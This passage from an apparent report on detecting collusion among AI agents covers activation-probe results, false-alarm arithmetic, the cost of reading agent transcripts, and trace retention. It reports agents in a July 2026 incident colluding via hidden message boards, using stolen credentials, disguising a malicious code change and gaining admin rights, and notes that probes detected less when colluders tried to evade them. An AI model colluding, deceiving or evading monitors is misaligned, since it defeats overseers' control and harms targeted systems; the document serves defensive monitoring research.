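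Reading the private channel helped when the collusion was explicit. In 40 pairs of runs with colluding agents, a language model that read the channel and reported its findings to the whole team cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Scoring agents by their activations

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose and colleagues tested whether activations could expose colluders whose messages look normal. They used a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To train it, they created 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should get a liver transplant. In the collusion runs, two agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option.

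The method records each agent's activations at the end of its public messages. Training then finds the direction d in which colluders' activations differ most consistently from those of honest agents. An agent with activations z receives the score z · d, and a higher score means that its activations more closely resemble a colluder's.

The monitor must then combine the four scores into one judgment about the group. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, the simplest rule takes the highest, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, giving 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0. A third trains a classifier on the average of the scores and how far apart they are. The remaining two rules use the agents' full activations. One feeds them all into a classifier, and the other measures how similar they are.

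The table below gives the range of AUROC across the five rules. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes were trained only on the committee scenarios. The other tasks included code review, stock recommendations and news writing. In the card game, two players secretly signalled to each other in their table talk.

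| Model | Committee | Other tasks | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

No rule was best everywhere, so an operator would have to choose one without knowing what kind of collusion to expect.

AUROC can also make a monitor look more useful than it is. On the other tasks, the best rule for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding groups when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of honest groups. That figure is rough, because the test had 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of nearly 3%.

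Colluders were harder to detect in larger groups, except in the card game, where they remained easy to detect. With two colluders among eight Qwen3-32B agents instead of four, AUROC on the other tasks fell to between 0.45 and 0.64. This is a bad sign for systems with hundreds of agents.

### Adding honest groups that look like colluders

In Rose and colleagues' training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could have learned to recognise the instruction instead of the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, using 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews.

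Their committees of three to eight agents held four rounds of public discussion and then voted. The main test had 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 harmless discussions. In 300 of the harmless ones, some agents received the same instruction to collude but refused. In another 600, agents coordinated honestly in a private channel. The rest included 700 ordinary discussions, as well as some in which agents openly stated a preference or the committee was under open pressure to cut costs. The monitors saw the public messages and the agents' activations, but not the private channel or the agents' instructions.

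The first pitfall was scoring a discussion after the vote. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it could not be used before the vote. The AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Even after a vote, operators could rarely use a rule that simple, because they would not know in advance which option the colluders wanted.

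The second pitfall was that a detector may pick up the instruction to collude instead of collusion itself. Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from agents that had refused to collude (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which looks for activations unlike those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

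They then trained a stronger probe with refusers and other lookalikes among its examples of harmless behaviour. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text and scored the same public messages again. The probe also flagged 59% of the cases in which agents had instructions to collude but did not act on them.

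Removing the instructions gives the probe unusual input, which may explain part of the drop. In repeat tests on code review and two other models, AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The instructions therefore account for most but not all of the signal.

The third pitfall was an unfair comparison with monitors that read text. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option in public before the vote. A classifier given the option every agent had supported in each round caught only 5% of attempts when set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless discussions. The public discussion often contained little evidence of collusion, so the text monitors could miss attempts even if they analyzed it well.

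| Monitor, before the vote | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Published probe, trained on the original scenarios | 7% | 0.76 |
| Published probe, retrained on the new data | 6% | 0.78 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 20% | 0.68 |
| Best language-model judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Stronger probe, which mostly reads the instruction | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% | 0.91 |

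A complete record would partly avoid the third pitfall, because it would include the private channel and the agents' instructions, so a reader could see the instruction to collude. But in July 2026 nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so even a complete record would not have contained such an instruction.

### Which claims about probes survive

Near-perfect detection does not survive these tests, but there is still good evidence that activations contain information about collusion that public messages lack.

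To separate the decision from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman invited agents to collude and told them that the choice was theirs. 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on the two groups can't rely on the instruction, since both received it. With the instructions removed, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the stronger probe. As a monitor, it still caught only 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help. Most of its worst false alarms were honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

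The researchers also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, without mentioning it in any prompt. These agents voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while the untouched model never did. The stronger probe distinguished the trained agents from the untouched model with an AUROC of 0.99, even on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for that option. At the alarm threshold set earlier, it flagged every colluding group, but also 28% of the groups that used the untouched model. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. Both probes may have detected a trace of the training text instead of the goal.

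The stronger probe could also identify the colluders exactly, but this mostly showed which agents had received the instruction. With a fixed threshold, its detection rate fell from 87% of attempts to 71% when agents knew that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when colluders were also instructed to evade it.

It is still unclear whether probes can detect collusion that nobody asked for. Both teams tested probes on a task designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents must approve or reject each other's work. A software fault stops the agents from sending each other enough information to check the work properly, but they sometimes approve it anyway. In Rose and colleagues' runs, three of the five rules did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than guessing.

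The two teams disagree about whether reading the text would have worked better. On Shi and colleagues' original runs, Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple word classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. In their own runs, Rose and colleagues had a language model read the agents' justifications and reflections, and found collusive reasoning in only two of 229 rounds. Rose's team also could not tell whether the agents had colluded on purpose or just shown poor judgment.

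### Nine real alarms among a thousand

When collusion is rare, even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose ten of an operator's million traces contain collusion, and the monitor flags 90% of those ten and 0.1% of the rest. It would raise nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

If a share q of traces contains collusion, s is the monitor's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate, then:

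share of alarms that are real = qs ÷ (qs + (1 − q)f)

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 111,000 harmless traces. Nobody has tested a collusion probe near that rate. Mohsin and Rahman's strictest test allowed false alarms on 0.1% of 3,894 harmless discussions, or about four. At that setting, the stronger probe caught 70% of attempts and the one trained on decisions caught 24%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.001%, an operator would need to test the monitor on about 300,000 traces known to be harmless, with no alarms.

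False-alarm rates can also change when agents are given a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on one of their tasks and applied it to the other, the rate rose to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. In a million traces, a rise from 1% to 4% would mean 30,000 more false alarms. An operator could reset the threshold using harmless traces from the new task.

Comparing traces with each other increases the number of false alarms. A thousand runs form 499,500 pairs, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 500 false alarms if it examined every pair. If the records show that only 2,000 pairs had any contact, the monitor can examine just those and raise about two. Accurate links between traces therefore reduce false alarms even when the monitor itself doesn't improve.

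A second check can remove many false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about eight real and ten false alarms remain from the original 1,009. The combined sensitivity falls to 81%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A probe and a judge might both flag agents that coordinate honestly in private, and then the second check would remove far fewer false alarms.

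A monitor can also accumulate evidence over time. In a method that Rose and colleagues describe but have not yet tested on a large scale, each group starts with a value of 1. After each period, the monitor multiplies this value by a number that reflects the new evidence and averages at most 1 for honest groups. The monitor raises an alarm when the value reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of an honest group ever setting off the alarm is at most α, however long the monitor watches.

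With α at 0.1%, the alarm goes off when a group's value reaches 1,000. If a colluding group's value doubles every day, it passes this level on the tenth day, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The operator must be able to recognise the same group across all ten days. If the monitor watches a million honest groups, it could still raise up to about 1,000 false alarms.

### Why more recording cannot repair a weak monitor

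A monitor can detect a case only if the evidence is on record and the monitor recognises it. The overall chance of detection therefore has a simple upper limit:

chance of detection ≤ coverage × sensitivity

Coverage here is the share of cases whose evidence the operator has recorded, and sensitivity applies only to those cases. The actual detection rate is lower if some records are unlinked or nobody reads them.

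The best language-model judge in Mohsin and Rahman's test caught 25% of attempts. With 90% coverage, an operator using a similar judge would detect at most 22.5% of attempts. Recording everything would raise this limit to 25%. Keeping 90% coverage but using a monitor that caught 50% would raise it to 45%.

Recording more can improve sensitivity if it adds a kind of evidence that was missing, such as the text of the note in the billing case. Keeping more traces that also omit the note would not help.

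Operators will also find sensitivity much harder to measure than coverage, because they have few confirmed cases of real collusion to test a monitor on. Most published figures come from agents that researchers told to collude. On Shi and colleagues' task, where nobody told the agents to collude, several probes did no better than guessing. A monitor that only guesses flags about the same share of collusive cases as harmless ones, so if its threshold allows 1% false alarms, it will detect about 1% of collusion even with a complete record.

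## What capturing, storing and reading traces costs

Spending more on better monitors leaves less of the budget for fuller records. The budget covers *capture* (writing a record and sending it off the machine), *storage* (keeping it) and *reading* (having a person or a model examine it). For ordinary web services, sending and storing traces cost the most and reading them costs little, but for AI agents, reading traces costs more than sending and storing them.

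### Web services

Recording traces on the machine where they are produced adds so little overhead that Hindsight does it for every request. Zhang and colleagues mention Android tools that record the start and end of every function and slow programs by less than 3%. The main constraint is sending the data off the machine. One commercial tracing product accepts less than 350 kilobytes a second from each machine, and vendors sample or drop spans above such limits.

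Storage is where the bill becomes large. Alibaba's large e-commerce system generated between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day in early 2024 (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). Huang and colleagues also looked at the five Alibaba services with the most trace data, which produced 7,639 gigabytes a day. At $0.50 per gigabyte per month, storing all of it would cost about $114,590 a month:

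7,639 GB × 30 days × $0.50 ≈ $114,590

This pays for keeping one month of traces for one month. Each extra month of retention adds the same amount to the monthly bill, so keeping these traces for six months would cost almost $690,000 a month. At the same price, storing the e-commerce system's traces would cost around $300 million a month, although a company of Alibaba's size presumably pays much less for storage. Engineers work hard to shrink traces because of bills like these. If Mint cut the five services' storage to 2.7% of its original size, as it did in tests, their bill for one month's retention would fall to about $3,100.

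Reading traces makes up very little of these budgets, because simple programs can count errors and delays, and engineers look up individual traces only when something has gone wrong.

### AI agents

The transcripts from the July 2026 incident were often many millions of tokens long. At roughly four characters per token, a five-million-token transcript is 20 megabytes of text, which would cost about one cent a month to store at the price Huang and colleagues used. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, storing them would cost about $12 a month.

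Capturing traces also adds little overhead. Recording agents from outside slowed them by about 3% to 8% in tests of AgentSight and AgentLoupe. If the agent took ten hours to produce its 20 megabytes, it generated less than 600 bytes a second, far below the 350 kilobytes a second that the commercial product accepts.

Reading traces costs far more. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, OpenAI announced lower prices from 30 July 2026 for Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family. The price of Sol, the strongest model, fell on 21 August from $5 to $4 per million input tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI promised to keep this promotional price until at least 21 November.

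| What the operator buys for one transcript of five million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Storage for a month | $0.01 |
| One reading by Luna, at $0.20 per million tokens | $1 |
| One reading by Terra, at $2 | $10 |
| One reading by Sol, at $4 | $20 |
| A share of the July 2026 investigation | About $300 |

The prices for single readings exclude the model's answers, which cost five or six times as much per token but are usually short. Sol accepts at most 922,000 tokens at a time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, so an operator would have to split this transcript into at least six pieces. A model that reads the pieces separately may miss connections between them.

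Even with Luna, reading a gigabyte of text once costs about 100 times as much as storing it for a month. The ratio would be much the same for a web service's traces, and having Luna read everything the five Alibaba services recorded would cost over $11 million a month. Web services don't need a language model to read their traces, because a program can find a slow request by comparing two numbers. But agents' plans are in prose, and so far only people and language models can read them well enough to judge what the agents were trying to do.

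### What $400,000 bought

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That works out to about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts.

List prices give a similar figure. Sol still cost $5 per million input tokens during the investigation, so reading a five-million-token transcript once cost $25, and the investigators' twelve searches of the full set would have cost $300 per transcript. The match is partly coincidence. The $400,000 also paid for analysing the 1.2 million entries on the message board, tracing messages to their authors, estimating when each action took place, and running earlier versions of the work on smaller sets of transcripts. The transcripts may also have averaged fewer than five million tokens, and text a model has recently processed can cost a tenth of the normal price.

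The $300 covers only the model's work. It leaves out the time of the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and more time writing elsewhere, and of the OpenAI staff who collected data and answered questions. An operator planning its own investigation would need to budget for this work separately.

The investigators could not fully trust the analysis they paid for. One model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, but Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have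 avoided most of these errors.

However, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read all the transcripts once if each were five million tokens long.

The models also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could use. The investigators did not have time to read much of what three of the twelve searches had found, including the final search for agents evading security checks. An operator that pays for more machine analysis than its staff can check may miss warnings.

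### The price of routine monitoring

Routine monitoring can be much simpler than an investigation, because the monitor only has to decide which runs deserve a closer look. A cheap model might be enough for that, but OpenAI monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI employee. At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. The company sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. In a reply to a reader, someone who appears to be the same employee said that several monitors, including older models, check every run.

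The post does not give a cost, but list prices allow a rough comparison with the cost of running an agent. Suppose an agent that uses Sol has a transcript of five million tokens, one million of which it wrote itself. At $20 per million output tokens, the writing costs $20, and the tokens the agent reads add to that. Having Luna read the finished transcript once would add at most 5% to the cost of the run, while having Sol read it could add up to 100%. Monitoring every run with a cheap model therefore looks affordable for most operators, but having several strong models read every run could cost more than running the agents.

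Reading speed matters as well as price. OpenAI at first limited the investigators to 40 million tokens a minute and later raised this to 400 million. Reading 30,000 transcripts of five million tokens each would take about 62 hours at the lower rate and just over six at the higher one. An operator that wants to stop an attack in progress has to read transcripts as agents produce them, and may have to pay to reread earlier parts when new evidence changes their meaning.

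### Dividing $90,000 between 30,000 runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 30,000 runs in a month, two of which belong to a pair of colluding agents. The company has $90,000 to spend on reading the runs, and each deep reading costs $300, as in the July 2026 investigation.

If the company spends everything on deep readings of random runs, it can afford 300, or 1% of the total. It reads any given member of the pair with probability 1%, so the chance of reading at least one is

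1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

and the chance of reading both is 0.01%.

Now suppose a cheap model first scans every run for $1, roughly what Luna would cost. The scan costs $30,000 and leaves $60,000, enough for 200 deep readings. If it flags no more than 200 runs, the company can read them all. If it also flags each member of the pair independently with probability 0.7, the company has a 1 − 0.3² = 91% chance of reading at least one member and a 0.7² = 49% chance of reading both.

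This plan depends on some generous assumptions. One is that the scan flags at most about 0.7% of all runs, including false alarms. If it flags 600 runs, the company can read only a third of them. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change, if the company picks flagged runs at random whenever it can't read them all.

| How the company chooses runs for deep reading | Reads at least one member | Reads both |
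|---|---|---|
| 300 at random, with no scan | 2% | 0.01% |
| Scan flags each member with probability 70%, and at most 200 runs | 91% | 49% |
| The same, but it always flags both members or neither | 70% | 70% |
| Scan flags each member with probability 70%, and 600 runs | 41% | 5% |
| Scan flags each member with probability 25%, and 300 runs | 31% | 3% |
| Scan is no better than guessing | 1.3% | 0.004% |

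The 25% row is probably closest to what operators can achieve today. The best language-model judge in Mohsin and Rahman's tests caught 25% of collusion attempts and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless discussions. That judge saw a whole group's discussion, and a scan that sees one agent's run at a time might do worse. Even at 25%, the scan makes the company about 15 times as likely to read one of the two runs as random reading does.

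The scan doesn't have to be very good at detecting collusion to be worth its cost. It uses a third of the budget, so the company can do only two-thirds as many deep readings. When the scan flags more runs than the company can read, reading flagged runs still beats reading random ones if the scan flags colluding runs more than 1.5 times as often as runs in general. But it might not do so for collusion like the billing case, in which each run looks innocent alone. The company would then have spent $30,000 on a scan that slightly reduced its chances of catching the collusion.

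Reading a run also may not be enough to recognise collusion in it. If the evidence is split between two runs, the company needs to read both, and the 91% in the second row falls to 49%. Good links can recover much of that loss, because an investigator who finds something odd in a deep reading can follow a recorded link to the other agent's run and read that too, for another $300. The company should therefore reserve some money for runs that the scan did not flag but that turn out to be linked to one it did.

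### Adding a random sample

A scan can miss the same kind of collusion every month, and a company that reads only the flagged runs won't find out. It can check for such gaps by also reading some runs at random, but deep readings are an expensive way to do this. Twenty would cost $6,000, and if all twenty were clean, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 15% of runs contained collusion.

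For the same $6,000, Sol could read 300 random runs once at $20 each. The company would then spend its budget as follows:

| Purpose | Runs | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan by a cheap model | 30,000 | $1 | $30,000 |
| Deep readings of flagged runs | 180 | $300 | $54,000 |
| Random sample read by a stronger model | 300 | $20 | $6,000 |

If the scan flags exactly 200 runs, the company now reads 90% of them. Its chance of reading at least one of the pair falls from 91% to about 86%, and its chance of reading both falls from 49% to about 40%. In return, if all 300 randomly sampled runs are clean, the company can conclude that at most about 1% of runs contain collusion that Sol can recognise. This 1% sample would probably miss a single pair but catch members of a very large group. Sol and Luna come from the same developer and may miss the same things, so a model from a different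 developer would be safer for the random sample.

### Will reading soon be cheap enough to do in full?

The company's budget would cover many more deep readings if they became cheaper, and prices have been falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For one set of PhD-level science questions, the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

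If deep readings followed the same trend, their price would drop from $300 to about $23 in a year and under $2 in two. The company could then read all 30,000 runs in depth for about $53,000. But Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows, from a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a deep reading would still cost almost $14 after two years, and $90,000 would pay for about 22% of the runs.

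The trend also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can find two colluding agents in millions of tokens. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real costs.

Agents improve too, so a monitor that could follow last year's agents may not understand this year's. If an operator always uses the strongest model, as OpenAI does, its costs depend on that model's price. In the summer of 2026, Sol's input price fell by 20%, while Luna's fell by 80%. Agents may also work for longer and in greater numbers, so the amount of text to read could grow as fast as the price of reading it falls. The time of the people who check the results will probably not get cheaper.

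### Privacy and the security of the store

A full record of the billing company's agents would include customers' invoices, employees' messages and any passwords the agents used. Leaving out the text would protect that information but also remove the note that connected agents A and B.

Two-stage reading is a partial solution, because people need to see only the runs that a model has flagged. OpenAI does this with its coding agents, according to IT Brief UK. The monitor sees whole conversations, and people see only those that look problematic. In the example budget, at most 480 of the 30,000 runs would get more than the cheap scan, and people could read only the passages that the stronger models picked out. If the models belong to another company, however, the operator has shared every transcript with that company, even if nobody there reads one.

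Storing every transcript in one place also gives agents a target. The July 2026 agents attacked Hugging Face partly to find records of other ExploitGym runs, and an operator's own trace store would be just as useful to agents trying to learn how their monitors make decisions.

Attackers might want to change the records as well as read them. By the time OpenAI copied the July message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that ran the package repository. Wijk and colleagues consider it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but they can't rule it out. A second copy on a separate system would remove much of this doubt. The company's 30,000 runs take up 600 gigabytes at 20 megabytes each, so a second copy would cost about $280 a month.

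Secrecy makes outside checks harder. The investigators had to work on OpenAI's premises. Their private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty, to protect its intellectual property, and they paraphrased others. Sol's safeguards against hacking also interfered with their analysis at first, and they needed OpenAI to give them access without those safeguards. An operator should arrange such access before an incident occurs.

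### How long to keep the records

Keeping agent traces for a long time is affordable. If the company kept every run for six months, it would pay about $1,700 a month for storage, less than 2% of its budget for reading traces. Six months of retention would also have covered the July 2026 incident, in which agents had been using improvised message boards since May when outside investigators began work at the end of July.

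The retention period should cover shared storage as well as transcripts. OpenAI lost the agents' earlier message board when it replaced the package repository on 6 July. Two weeks later it copied 20 million cache entries. Storing all their names would cost only about $2 a month, at 250 bytes each. An operator can usually afford to save a compromised server's contents before wiping it.

The law may soon set a minimum for logging. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws specify otherwise. After amendments in 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI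 Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Annex III covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the rules probably won't apply to most coding agents.

A duty to log events also doesn't necessarily require a company to keep full transcripts or link different agents' records. The company could comply and still be unable to connect Monday's deleted test to Tuesday's overcharging.

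European data protection law, however, allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. An operator could respond by deleting the text of ordinary runs after six months and keeping only a shorter record of which agents read and wrote which files. If investigators discovered a colluding group a year later, they could still see which agents had been in contact, but not what those agents had told each other.
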